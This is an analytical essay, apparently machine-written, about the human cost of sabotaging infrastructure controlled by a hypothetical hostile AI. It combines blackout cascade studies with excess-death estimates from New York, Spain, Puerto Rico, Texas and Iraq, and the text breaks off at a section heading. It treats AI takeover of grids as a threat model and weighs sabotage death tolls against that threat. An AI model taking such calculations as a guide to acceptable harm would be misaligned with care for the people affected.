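# The cost to people of sabotaging infrastructure run by a hostile AI

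## Why cutting an AI's power also cuts people's water, food and heat

Households and hospitals use the same electricity, water, transport, communications and payment services as computers. If AI systems came to run these services and people then lost control of the systems, anyone who shut down the services to stop the AI would also cut off water, food deliveries and heating for the people they meant to free. Here, a hostile AI is an AI system or group of systems that acts outside human control and against people's vital interests. The resistance is anyone, organised or not, who tries to end the hostile AI's control over society by force, sabotage or refusal to work. The self-inflicted cost is the death and hardship that the resistance's own sabotage causes among the population it claims to defend.

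Nobody has fought a war against a hostile AI, so nobody has measured how much sabotaging its infrastructure would harm people. That harm limits what sabotage can achieve, because a resistance that wears down its own side faster than it wears down the machines will lose.

As of late 2026, the scenario is still hypothetical. Machine learning is used in infrastructure, but mostly to advise. Grid operators use it to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, water companies to look for leaks, logistics firms to plan routes and stock, and phone companies to manage network traffic. The automatic controls that balance a grid or start a pump are mostly older software that follows fixed rules, and control room staff can override them. For the scenario to happen, AI would have to take over operating these systems, and people would have to lose the means of taking back control. People already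 depend on the services these systems provide, regardless of who or what operates them.

### The 1995 passage

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years, wrote a long tract against industrial society, which The Washington Post (1995) printed. In it he imagined people handing more and more decisions to machines because the machines decided better, until running society became too complex for people to take over again. At that stage, he wrote, "turning them off would amount to suicide". The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in a book, where Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it before he knew who had written it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, a widely read essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane" but acknowledged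 "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

In his passage, Kaczynski describes people gradually becoming unable to do without machines, though the machines never seize anything. People would depend on a hostile AI in the same way, even though it opposed them.

Kaczynski also didn't estimate how many people would die if the machines were turned off, which he said would amount to suicide. Elsewhere in the tract he conceded that if the industrial system broke down suddenly "many people will die", because the world's population could no longer feed itself without advanced technology. He argued that because the system keeps growing, a later collapse would be worse, so revolutionaries who hasten it might save lives overall. That argument works only if the system was going to collapse anyway. If it wasn't, the people who bring it down are responsible for all of the deaths. In *The Unabomber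 and the Future of Industrial Society*, a 1996 reply from the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate*, Fulano objected more bluntly that people already depend on the machines, and that Kaczynski was recommending the suicide he described.

Kaczynski wanted industrial society gone for good and ignored how long services would stay off. Most people who resisted a hostile AI would presumably want to keep the waterworks, so they would have reason to care about the length of an outage. The harm grows by the hour, which makes "suicide" a poor word for it. Losing power for an afternoon would mostly inconvenience people, but a month without it would change the country greatly.

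### Where the timetable comes from

*Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2010) is the most detailed official account of what fails in a power cut, and when. Written for the German parliament's technology-assessment office, it examines a power cut of at least two weeks across several German states. The full text, published in 2011 as a paper of the federal parliament (Deutscher Bundestag), follows water and sewage almost hour by hour. The study is about what engineers call a cascade, in which one service fails because another it depends on has failed. For example, water stops because the pumps have no power.

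The study by Petermann and colleagues gives only an estimate, because Germany has never had a blackout on that scale. The outages they could learn from had lasted a week at most and stayed local, as they note in the book edition, *What happens during a blackout*. For the water chapter they interviewed operators and disaster officials, but they warned that a few interviews reveal little about a country with over 6,200 water suppliers and 6,900 sewage operators, all differently equipped and some helped by sloping terrain. The study is also more than fifteen years old. Germans now pay by card more often and their phones depend more on powered equipment at home, which probably makes the effects of a blackout worse, but more of them own solar panels and batteries, which helps some households.

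Rich countries may cope badly with losing power. The German political journal APuZ (2024) describes a "vulnerability paradox", in which a supply that hardly ever fails creates new weaknesses because people come to rely on it. In a town that loses power every week, people keep water drums and cash, and some own generators. The German timetable therefore fits dense, well-served cities best, and villages with wells and wood stoves would follow a slower one.

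How soon each service fails depends on how long its backup supplies last. In *Mein Krankenhaus auf einen weitreichenden Strom- und Infrastrukturausfall vorbereiten*, a guide for hospital managers, the Austrian blackout specialist Herbert Saurugg assumes that hospitals have several days of emergency power. The other figures in the table come from the German study.

| What people draw on | How long it lasts without the grid | Source |
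|---|---|---|
| Water in elevated tanks | A few hours to a day | Deutscher Bundestag |
| Generator fuel on livestock farms | Usually 24 hours | Petermann and colleagues |
| Emergency power at food warehouses | Rarely over two days | Petermann and colleagues |
| Government's own communication networks | Two to three days | Petermann and colleagues |
| Food on shop shelves | A few days | Petermann and colleagues |
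| Hospital generators | Several days | Saurugg |
| Generator fuel at waterworks | About five days | Deutscher Bundestag |

Almost everything in it runs out inside a week.

### The first hours

Electric trains stop, some of them in tunnels. Traffic lights go out, junctions jam, and ambulances get stuck. Landline phones stop working immediately in most homes. Mobile phones keep their charge but lose the network, because base stations overload within minutes as everyone calls at once, or shut down when their short-lived backup power runs out. Cash machines and card readers stop working.

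Spain and Portugal went through this stage in April 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that millions of people could not take a train, pay by card or get to work for most of a Monday. By the next day the operators had restored 99 percent of the grid, so the outage did not reach the later stages.

Filling stations close too, because fuel pumps run on electricity. This has little effect for the first few hours, since most vehicles have some fuel in the tank, but it becomes a serious problem once generators across the region need more diesel.

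Without electricity, heating fails in most homes, even those that burn gas or oil, because an ordinary boiler needs power for its controls and water pump. Heat pumps run entirely on electricity. How soon the loss of heating becomes dangerous depends on the season and the building. It is only a nuisance in July, though losing air conditioning can be more serious. In January, an old person in a badly insulated flat may be in danger by the second night.

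Water lasts a little longer because tanks on high ground keep the pressure up for a while. According to the Deutscher Bundestag paper, pressure falls between four and eight hours into the outage, and districts at the edge of the network lose supply. Upper floors of tall buildings can lose water too. Between eight and 24 hours, the tanks run dry and water standing in the system starts to go bad. Households downhill from a spring-fed source may notice very little.

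All of this is bearable for a healthy adult, but much less so for someone who needs powered equipment to breathe. *HHS emPOWER Program* (Finne, 2025), a presentation from the US health department, counts more than 4.5 million people living independently who rely on powered medical equipment, on certain essential services such as home oxygen deliveries, or on both. That is roughly one American in 75, and it covers only people on Medicare, the public insurance for those over 65 and some younger disabled people. NOAA's *emPOWER Map*, a page from the US weather and ocean agency, gives a narrower count of over 2.4 million, which includes only equipment users.

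Neither figure forecasts deaths. HHS's *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography* counts people who use ventilators, oxygen concentrators (which draw oxygen from room air), home dialysis machines and mechanical heart pumps, but also those who use electric beds, wheelchairs and scooters. A person who depends on a ventilator can survive only until its battery runs out, while a person whose wheelchair loses power is stranded and at risk of dying only if no one comes to help. However, HHS warns that its totals may be too low because of how Medicare records claims.

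Help may not reach people who depend on powered medical equipment. In 2013 the department tested its data in New Orleans, where Finne reports that 611 people had a claim for an oxygen concentrator or a ventilator. Fifteen of them were on the city's register of residents with special needs, and eight were on the electric company's. More than half would need help in an emergency, and 41 percent had no plan for one. Even in a city with a recent history of catastrophe, the authorities did not know about most of the people who would die first in a power cut, and a resistance would know even less.

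### The first three days

Once the tanks are empty, the water supply depends on generators. Operators told the German team that a waterworks with emergency power can run at 30 to 60 percent of its normal output, and that they would try to do this, mainly to maintain hygiene in the cities. The water may need boiling, but many households would by then have no way to boil it.

Power cuts also disrupt sewage disposal. Toilets don't flush without water. With less water from showers and washing machines to dilute it, sewage thickens, settles in the drains and blocks them. Where it has to be pumped uphill, it can come back out of the pipes. During a 2005 power cut in the Münsterland, a rural part of north-western Germany, crews dealt with this by emptying the collecting tanks and hauling the sewage to the next downhill stretch in farm slurry tankers. This worked for small and medium volumes, but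 it is hard to see it working for a city the size of Hamburg.

Private car traffic drops quickly after the first day as people run short of fuel. Ports stop working because cranes and conveyor belts have no power, and since seaports handle goods for whole regions, the shortage reaches places that still have electricity. Large airports have enough reserves to run a limited number of flights throughout the outage.

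A power cut disrupts the food supply at several points at once. Most processing plants stop immediately. Warehouses hold large stocks, but most of the food is frozen, and few warehouses can keep it cold past the second day. Generators on livestock farms usually run out of fuel after 24 hours. The largest pig and poultry sheds are hit hardest, because nobody can feed, water and ventilate several thousand animals by hand. Petermann and colleagues expected that these animals would often not survive even a few hours without power. Shoppers who have cash empty the shelves. Banks can keep settling accounts with one another for a long time on emergency power, but a family without cash has no way to spend the money in its account. The German team expected this to cause resentment and some violent quarrels, but they also expected a good deal of kindness and declined to predict which would dominate.

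After 24 hours the health service is clearly failing. Most surgeries and pharmacies have closed. Some dialysis centres and care homes have to send their patients away, and hospitals are the obvious place for them to go. Patients with kidney failure usually need dialysis about three times a week, so by about day three a missed session is urgent for all of them. Hospitals have enough fuel for several days of power, but Saurugg expects normal service to shrink drastically within hours, long before the fuel runs out. Hospitals also can't easily make room for new patients. Emergency plans call for sending home as many patients as possible, but with no heat, water or home nursing outside, only people who can look after themselves can leave.

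A smaller version of this happened during a regional outage in a remote part of Australia. The chair of the inquiry that followed described it, in AAP's *Dodgy backup generator silence before major blackout*, as "no power, no phones, no internet and no fuel". The rest of the country was working and could send help.

### The first two weeks

The waterworks' own fuel runs out at about day five unless someone brings more. Hospitals, the police, the fire service and the phone companies need the same fuel deliveries. Whoever allocates diesel at this point is in effect deciding who lives, and under the German plans a public official with a legal mandate does this.

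Medicines run short during the first week because nobody in the affected region is making or delivering them. Petermann and colleagues single out insulin, banked blood and dialysis fluid. Medicines that spoil would remain only in hospitals, if anywhere. Most people with diabetes have some insulin at home, perhaps a few weeks' worth, but it keeps for a limited time outside a refrigerator, and people with type 1 diabetes cannot live long without it. The team expected a catastrophe by the end of the week at the latest, with damage to health and deaths on a scale beyond what local and regional services could handle.

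Hygiene gets worse over the same days, which raises the risk of infection. Fires become more likely as people cook, heat and light their homes with flames, and the fire brigade has less water to fight them. In a dense city, a fire that would normally gut one flat could destroy a block. Prisons have enough fuel for a few days, during which inmates stay locked in their cells. When it runs out, the authorities must move all the inmates or release some.

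The state can meet some of these needs. German law lets the government release its emergency grain reserve and requisition transport, and the army and the Red Cross can run field kitchens. Even with the greatest effort, though, the German team thought that food distribution would be very unsatisfactory. Germany also keeps about 5,200 emergency wells, or about one for every 16,000 people. These could keep people in a city from dying of thirst if they can reach the wells and someone keeps order in the queues.

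These remedies assume that help can come from outside the blackout, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a conflict with a hostile AI. In the German scenario, a few states lose power but the rest of Europe does not, and there is a government that everyone recognises. Even so, medical care in the blackout zone survives the first week only if supplies, equipment and trained staff arrive from outside. The German timetable is optimistic for a conflict with an AI that ran services across a continent, because sabotage might leave neither an unaffected region to send help nor a recognised government. Lorries and fuel depots might be under the AI's control, or idle because the AI had controlled them.

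It could also be pessimistic. A total blackout lasting two weeks over a wide area is a severe assumption, and a scattered resistance might cause only local outages, leaving nearby districts with power. An AI that relied on the grid would also have its own reasons to restore it.

### The first months

A long outage is a loss of electricity over a wide area that lasts for weeks or more, longer than most backup supplies can last. The US National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the president, examined such outages in a 2018 report, *Surviving a Catastrophic Power Outage*. According to the Washington Examiner (2018), in *Start prepping!*, the council urged Americans to prepare for up to six months without electricity, transport, fuel, money and health care. The council said that "people no longer keep enough essentials within their homes".

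In a two-week outage, how people fare depends on how long stocks last, and a household with a full larder is better off. After a month nearly all stocks have gone, including those of well-prepared households. In a six-month outage, people therefore depend on whether anyone can still mill flour, make insulin, treat water and grow next year's crop with less fertiliser and diesel.

After a power cut, a city's water and sewer pipes could stay usable for longer than most residents could remain there. The Deutscher Bundestag paper predicts no lasting corrosion damage to concrete sewers in the first four to six weeks of standstill, and normally none to the water network at all.

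Nobody has worked out well how many people would leave or where they would go. The official studies have little detail on this. They exist to help governments plan, and a government can plan to bridge a gap in supply that lasts days or a couple of weeks. For a gap of half a year, the advice is essentially to prevent it.

### Why lost communications slow every other repair

Repairs depend on messages. Someone reports that a street has no water, a dispatcher picks a crew, and the crew asks the depot for a part and a driver for fuel. Without phones or internet, people have to deliver each of these messages in person, and the trips use fuel when it is very scarce.

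Losing the phone networks makes them harder to restore. To bring them back over a wide area, workers would have to charge thousands of batteries and fill thousands of fuel tanks, which Petermann and colleagues judged practically impossible while the outage lasted. Lorries would have to deliver the fuel, but dispatchers would need the phones to send them out. The researchers found no plan for even a minimum service to the public in a long outage.

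When communications fail, warehouses cannot learn which shops have run out, and people having heart attacks cannot call an ambulance. Once the remote sensors at a waterworks fail, staff have to read the tank levels in person and find a way to get the numbers to the control room. Perhaps most damaging, officials in different states work from different information and so send scarce fuel and food to the wrong places.

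Recovery also depends on communication. When water returns, the supplier needs to tell people not to open every tap at once, because the surge can burst pipes. The supplier in Hamburg learned this in July 2007, after a fault at a nuclear power station cut off water to parts of the city. Public radio would keep working, since broadcasters have good backup power and millions of homes have a battery-powered radio. But radio only carries messages one way, so the supplier could use it to tell people to boil their water but not to find out who has none.

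The hostile AI may also control any network that still works during the outage. A resistance that wanted to coordinate relief, or just tell people how long the outage would last, would have to use a channel the AI could read or go without one. People who heard an announcement would have some reason to doubt who had made it.

### Counting the dead

When a blackout contributes to a death, the death certificate usually lists only a cause such as heart failure, pneumonia, kidney disease or carbon monoxide poisoning. Epidemiologists therefore count excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would have expected for that place and season without the blackout. If a city normally loses 200 people in a January week and loses 260 in the week of a blackout, the excess is 60. This method includes deaths that no one connected to the outage, but it depends on a good estimate of the normal figure,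 and in a small town random variation can be larger than the excess.

In a war against a hostile AI, the "expected" number of deaths depends on the baseline. Let *D*ₛ be the deaths that occur with sabotage, *D*₀ the deaths in an ordinary year, and *D*ₐ the deaths that the AI's rule would have caused if nobody had resisted. Excess deaths in the usual sense are *D*ₛ − *D*₀. The self-inflicted loss of life is *D*ₛ − *D*ₐ, but nobody can observe *D*ₐ.

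Much of the disagreement about sabotage is about that term, and it can persist even when people agree on every figure for water tanks and insulin. Someone who thinks a hostile AI would eventually kill everyone can accept almost any *D*ₛ short of the whole population, provided the sabotage has some chance of working. Someone who expects the AI to keep most people fed and powerless will see the sabotage as the main cause of death.

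### Stopping a service and destroying it

How far *D*ₛ climbs depends mostly on how long the services stay off, and so on whether anyone can turn them back on. A reversible stoppage, such as a strike or a switch-off, allows a quick restart. If the infrastructure is destroyed, the service stays off until someone builds a replacement. The extreme form of destruction is scorched earth, in which people wreck their own or occupied land, stores and infrastructure so that an enemy cannot use them.

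Stopping a service for long enough can destroy part of it. Sewage treatment, for example, relies largely on bacteria. After a stop of six to eight hours, a plant is back to full readiness in about an hour, and the more robust plants can stand idle for four or five days without serious trouble. Beyond that the bacteria die, and the operators must breed a new population and bring it in, even though the machinery still works. After a long stop in the drinking water supply, staff have to flush and disinfect the network before the water is safe to drink, which takes a lot of time and people. A resistance that meant only to pause a city's services would have broken some of them after a week or so, and restarting them would not undo the harm to patients who missed dialysis.

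A reversible stoppage is better for the population because it limits the harm and lets the people who ordered it change their minds when the hospitals start to fail. It is also a bargaining tool against a human government, which can end the stoppage by giving way. But if a hostile AI has some way to do the physical work, it can probably restart quickly whatever people can restart quickly. The stoppages that would hurt it for longest are the ones nobody can undo, and those would last beyond the first week, after which the German team expected large numbers of people to die.

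A selective shutdown would avoid this problem by cutting off the machines the AI uses and leaving people's services running. Whether this is possible depends on how separate the machines are from those services. Data centres often have their own generators and batteries, so a general blackout could stop the water supply while the AI's machines keep running.

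## Deaths recorded in real blackouts and grid failures

No long outage has ever hit a whole continent. The closest evidence of how many people would die from sabotaging the grid comes from epidemiologists' estimates of excess deaths in several smaller failures, which lasted from ten hours to several months. These estimates are much higher than official counts, which include only the deaths that a doctor or coroner linked to the event. For New York, Puerto Rico and Spain, the central estimates are more than ten times the official figure.

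### Two short blackouts

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a blackout stretched from New York City to Ontario and affected 55 million people. Power returned to parts of New York City by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. The city had over eight million residents. Water pumps stopped along with the lifts in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

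City officials attributed six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning. *Lights Out*, a paper by the epidemiologists Anderson and Bell, estimated about 90. They modeled the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, accounting for weather, day of the week, season and long-term trend, and measured how far deaths on the blackout days exceeded the number the model would otherwise predict. Accidental deaths more than doubled. Deaths from all other causes rose by 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 12 to 41 percent.

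Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* reports that 12 of the 90 died in accidents, 38 of heart and circulatory disease, three of respiratory problems and 37 of other conditions. Nearly nine in ten died of illnesses that kill New Yorkers every day, which helps explain why the official count missed them.

Anderson and Bell found that deaths did not dip below normal once the lights came back, and the risk stayed slightly raised for the rest of August. Deaths should have dipped if the blackout had only hastened deaths that were days away. Their estimate still rests on a couple of days in one city, and the model counts the effects of anything else unusual about those days as effects of the blackout.

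Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on 28 April 2025, in mild weather. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 147 more deaths than expected over three days, based on Spain's daily mortality monitoring system. The uncertainty interval ran from 35 fewer to 330 more, so chance could explain the whole excess. Of the 162 days in the comparison period, 11 had a larger three-day excess. The blackout also cut the monitoring system off from the civil registries for a few days, but the missing reports arrived later.

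Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, built a more careful baseline by adjusting for temperature, public holidays and the Covid years. They also tested three models on the weeks before the blackout to see which predicted daily deaths best. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over three days, with an interval of 28 to 300, nearly all of them on the two days after the blackout. They found no clear effect in Portugal. The excess they found was clearest among women aged 85 and over, whereas García-García and colleagues found the clearest excess among people aged 65 to 84.

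Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess in deaths over the full week in Spain either. They suggest that some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have, so fewer people died in the days after the spike. But ordinary variation over seven days can also obscure a two-day rise in deaths. The Spanish data therefore don't show whether the victims lost days or years of life, while the New York data suggest that victims there lost more than a few days.

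### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico, a US territory of about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017 and wrecked its electricity grid. For months the government's death toll stood at 64. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, found that by the end of the year the average household had gone 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage. This is the best-documented long outage in a place with modern hospitals, but the storm also flooded homes and blocked roads, so the deaths can't all be attributed to the outage.

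The government had stopped sharing its death records, so Kishore and colleagues visited 3,299 randomly chosen households, with 9,522 members, and asked who had died in 2017 and when. They found 38 deaths after the hurricane, which is a yearly rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people, 62 percent above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Scaled up to the island's population, the difference came to 4,645 excess deaths by 31 December.

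The interval around that number runs from 793 to 8,498. The Harvard FXB Center's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018) explains that it is so wide because deaths are rare and the estimate was extrapolated from only 38. Each person in the sample stood for about 360 islanders, so if ten of those 38 people had lived, the estimate would have fallen by some 3,600. The survey also missed people who lived alone and died, which biased the estimate downward. A rough correction for this raised the figure to 5,740.

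Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, used the death registry, which the government had by then opened to them. They modelled deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 by age, sex, season and the wealth of each municipality, then projected how many people would have died from September 2017 to February 2018 without a hurricane. The estimate depends heavily on how many people were still on the island. Assuming the population followed the census estimates, there were 1,191 excess deaths. Assuming it shrank as people fled, the model projected fewer deaths without a hurricane, so the excess rose to 2,975. The researchers preferred the second figure, which became the official toll.

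There is a strong case for adjusting the number of expected deaths to account for people who left Puerto Rico. George Washington University's full report, *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, estimated that the population fell from 3.33 million to 3.05 million in five months, or by about 8 percent. The size of the adjustment is harder to accept. It removes almost 1,800 expected deaths, or about 12 percent of what the island normally recorded over those six months. That would be right only if the people who left were more likely to die than those who stayed, yet Kishore and colleagues found that those who left had a median age of 25. Their survey could not reach households that had left altogether, so it may have missed older people who moved away with their families. Still, the narrow interval around the estimate of 2,975 excess deaths (2,658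 to 3,290) probably understates the uncertainty.

The survey and the registry study also cover different periods, which makes their estimates look further apart than they are. *Excess deaths and Hurricane María* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2020) quotes a figure of 2,098 excess deaths up to the end of December, based on Santos-Burgoa and colleagues' method. That figure is well inside the survey's interval. Spagat and van Weezel's own model, which uses monthly totals and ignores migration, gives 920 for the same months, with an interval that just includes zero. All but ten of those deaths fall in September and October. Spagat and van Weezel dismiss the survey as "almost meaningless" because its interval is so wide.

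The survey showed how people died, which a registry total cannot do. Relatives blamed about a third of the deaths after the storm on delayed or interrupted medical care, and fewer than one in ten directly on the hurricane. Around 14 percent of households could not get medicines at some point, and nearly 10 percent had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity.

In *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) counted 1,650 more death certificates from mid-September 2017 to March 2018 than in the same period a year earlier, without adjusting for people who had left Puerto Rico. They cite a review of all the estimates, which concluded that the true figure may be 3,000 to 3,500 after that adjustment. This range still excludes people who died after leaving. Researchers also found 514 additional deaths among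 people of Puerto Rican origin on the US mainland in the six months from October 2017 (Medical Xpress, 2022). Many of those who died may have lived there for years, so the hurricane may not explain all 514 deaths.

### Nursing homes in Texas and Florida

Both the cold and the loss of power kill people during a winter blackout, and a statewide death count combines the two. Researchers avoided this problem in Texas, where a storm in February 2021 brought snow and days of frost. The storm reached Houston's Harris County late on 14 February, according to *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*, and power cuts, burst pipes and food shortages followed.

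*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* compared 231 Texas nursing homes that reported losing power or water with more than 900 that did not. All of the homes went through the same storm, so the comparison largely removes the effect of the weather. Weekly mortality rose by 0.13 percentage points more in the homes that lost services (interval 0.03 to 0.23), which is about 130 additional deaths per 100,000 residents per week. The study doesn't separate the effect of losing power from that of losing water, and it relies on the homes' own reports.

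The Florida evidence is similar. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha et al., 2021) compared nursing home residents who lost power after Hurricane Irma in September 2017 with those who did not. Among those who lost power, deaths were roughly 25 percent higher over the first seven days and about 10 percent higher over 30 days. In both states, residents had trained staff in the building who knew who was at risk, which a frail person alone in a flat does not have.

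### Iraq after the 1991 bombing

Iraq has the least reliable death figures of any case here, though it should otherwise be the most useful, because an enemy destroyed the infrastructure on purpose and outside help was limited. In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States bombed the country and knocked out most of its generating capacity, and United Nations sanctions restricted trade for years afterwards.

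For adult deaths, *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* uses Iraqis' reports of when their brothers and sisters died. Reported deaths more than doubled when the bombing began, and deaths from war injuries then dropped to low levels. The paper also cites Beth Osborne Daponte, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, who estimated that 49,000 to 63,000 Iraqi soldiers died. None of these figures separate out civilians who died because a pump or a hospital had no electricity, and the sibling analysis stops before the sanctions ended.

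Children are the group most exposed to dirty water, and estimates of their deaths differ widely. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of Iraq in 2000, cites two estimates of how many children under five died because of the war and sanctions. One team estimated 380,000 to 480,000 deaths between 1991 and 1998, and another estimated no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. Per year, the first estimate is at least four times the second. The first team attributed the gap partly to different data sources.

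Surveys taken during and after wars have a poor record. Spagat and van Weezel complain that they often have huge margins of error and lump violent deaths together with indirect ones. They argue that unrepresentative samples or fabricated data have discredited some of the best-known surveys, including one of Iraq after the 2003 invasion. It would be unsafe to treat either estimate of child deaths as the death toll from losing a grid. Even a perfect count could not show how many deaths were due to the bombing, the sanctions or the government's own conduct.

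### The rates side by side

To compare outages of different sizes, divide the excess deaths by the population and by the time without power. With *E* excess deaths among *P* people who spent *w* weeks without electricity, the weekly rate per 100,000 people is

*r* = 100,000 × *E* / (*P* × *w*).

Spain had 167 excess deaths among roughly 45 million people on the mainland, and the blackout lasted ten hours, or 0.06 of a week, so *r* is about 6. The Puerto Rican rows count deaths up to the end of December because the survey's 84-day average also ends then.

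| Case | People affected | Time without power | Season | Excess deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people per week without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York 2003, Anderson and Bell | Over 8 million | Up to about 28 hours | Hot summer | About 90 | About 7 |
| Spain 2025, Konstantinoudis and Riou | About 45 million | About 10 hours | Mild spring | 167 (28 to 300) | 6 (1 to 11) |
| Puerto Rico 2017, survey by Kishore and colleagues | 3.4 million | 84 days on average | Tropical autumn | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) | 11 (2 to 21) |
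| Puerto Rico 2017, registry, allowing for departures, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | Tropical autumn | 2,098 (1,872 to 2,315) | 5 |
| Puerto Rico 2017, registry, ignoring departures, Spagat and van Weezel | 3.3 million | 84 days on average | Tropical autumn | 920 (−40 to 1,870) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| Texas 2021 | Residents of 231 nursing homes | Days | Hard frost | 0.13 points on weekly mortality | No rate for the general population |
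| Iraq from 1991 | Whole country | Unclear, with years of damage | All | Under-fives only: at most 68,000 by 1996, or 380,000 to 480,000 by 1998 | Not calculable |

The rates are less precise than they look. Some New Yorkers had power back within 12 hours, while a few areas reportedly went without it for up to four days. Spreading New York's 90 deaths over two full days would lower its rate to about 4.

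### Duration, weather and age

Most of the central estimates are between 5 and 11, whether the outage lasted ten hours or twelve weeks. This is surprising because harm accelerates in the German timetable as tanks, fuel and medicines run out, so a twelve-week outage should kill far more people per week than one lasting an afternoon.

Part of the explanation is that deaths from a short blackout mostly come after the power returns, so dividing them by ten hours produces a high weekly rate that no population endured for a week. In Puerto Rico, Santos-Burgoa and colleagues' estimates imply that the rate fell from about six excess deaths per 100,000 people in each calendar week up to the end of October to about three in each week of November and December. By then, many households had electricity again, and some of the frailest people had already died or left.

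Kishore and colleagues found that death rates were no higher in the remotest districts than in the towns, even though the remotest districts went without power the longest. There, 83 percent of households had none for the rest of the year. The survey recorded only 38 deaths, so it could easily have missed a difference. People in the hills may also have depended less on pumps, lifts and clinics to begin with.

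Weather seems to matter a lot. Deaths rose by 28 percent in New York, where temperatures were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), but by only around 4 percent over three days in Spain, where the weather was mild. New York's blackout also lasted nearly three times as long, so heat alone can't explain the difference. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki et al., 2024) found little effect on mortality from a typhoon blackout around Tokyo, although Konstantinoudis and Riou cite the same study for an 11 percent rise in deaths over three days. None of these cases involved a long outage in a cold city, though Ukraine's wartime winters come closer.

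Age affects the risk of death more than anything else researchers have measured. The figure from the Texas nursing homes, about 130 per 100,000 a week, is nearly 20 times New York's rate for all ages. About three-quarters of the people who died in Puerto Rico after the hurricane were 65 or older, but the same was true the year before, so the outage mostly increased deaths from the usual causes at the usual ages. Cowan and colleagues found that deaths from sepsis rose by 38 percent, from Alzheimer's disease by 19 percent and from heart disease by 14 percent. Registered deaths of children fell, perhaps because so many families had left.

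In Iraq, young children seem to have died in large numbers, whichever estimate is closer to the truth. The usual explanation is that dirty water and poor food kill small children first, while a loss of medical care kills old people first. Most children in Puerto Rico kept getting clean water and food. Poverty also mattered, with deaths in the island's poorest municipalities 43 percent above the expected number.

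### Why these rates cannot be scaled up

The rates are good enough to use for a short local outage. If sabotage cut power to a city of one million people for three days, a rate of 7 would mean about 30 deaths, and most of the victims would look like ordinary patients with heart disease. Militants have attacked Berlin's grid on this scale.

Even extrapolating from one city to another involves a guess. After a storm blacked out much of Baltimore in the summer of 2012, the Simply Statistics blog post *The power of power* (2012) applied New York's 28 percent increase in deaths to Baltimore's usual 17 deaths a day and estimated about 14 excess deaths over three days. The post called the assumption that New York's rate applied to Baltimore "a BIG if".

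Santos-Burgoa and colleagues' rate of 5 deaths per 100,000 people per week, applied to a continent of 500 million for a year, would mean 1.3 million deaths, or 260 per 100,000. That would raise a death rate like Puerto Rico's before the hurricane by about 30 percent. The year would be terrible, but most societies could survive it, and a resistance might think the sabotage worth those deaths.

Kidney patients show why the figure is far too low. According to Cowan and colleagues, many Puerto Ricans with kidney failure rely on two dialysis providers that treat 2,000 to 4,000 patients each. Few people with kidney failure live more than a couple of weeks without treatment. If dialysis had stopped for good, at least 4,000 of those patients would have died, more than Santos-Burgoa and colleagues estimated for all causes combined. Registered deaths from end-stage kidney disease rose only from 490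 to 556, so nearly all the patients must have kept getting dialysis, either from clinics with generators or off the island.

This was possible because the rest of the United States was intact. Ships brought diesel, generators and food, and repair crews came from the mainland. People could also leave, and about a quarter of a million did. Kishore and colleagues found that 41 percent of those who left their homes because of the storm went to the mainland, where the hospitals were working.

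The short blackouts also happened near places that still had power. Most of the United States had power during the New York blackout. In Spain, parts of the north and of Andalusia, the regions nearest the lines to France and Morocco, were reconnected within about five hours. Even under sanctions, Iraq had some access to foreign aid, and its neighbours had working power stations.

Every measured rate therefore describes people who lost power while other places still had it. Without outside suppliers, generators stop when the local diesel runs out, and the patients who depend on them start to die at around the same time. A longer outage makes this more likely, and so does a wider one, because each additional region without power needs help and can no longer give it.

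Other errors make the estimate too high. The Puerto Rican figures include deaths from wind and floods that sabotage would not cause. The death rate might also fall after the first weeks, as it did in Puerto Rico, because the frailest people would die first. People also adapt, and if the resistance gave warning, they could store water and move sick relatives. Correcting for these errors might halve the estimate, but the loss of outside supplies would have a much larger effect, because everything would run short, not only care. The 1.3 million is better read as a minimum, and how far the true number exceeds it depends mainly on food, which never ran out in New York, Spain or Puerto Rico.

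## Models of a long collapse: crop losses, famine and the 90 percent claim

According to the best-known estimate of what would happen if food ran out, a year without electricity would kill up to 90 percent of Americans, or about 300 million people. A resistance that believed this could justify a year-long national blackout only if it also thought the hostile AI would otherwise kill nearly everyone. The estimate was not based on a model, but researchers have since modelled how far harvests, trade and industry would fall, which allows a rough check.

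### How the number reached Congress

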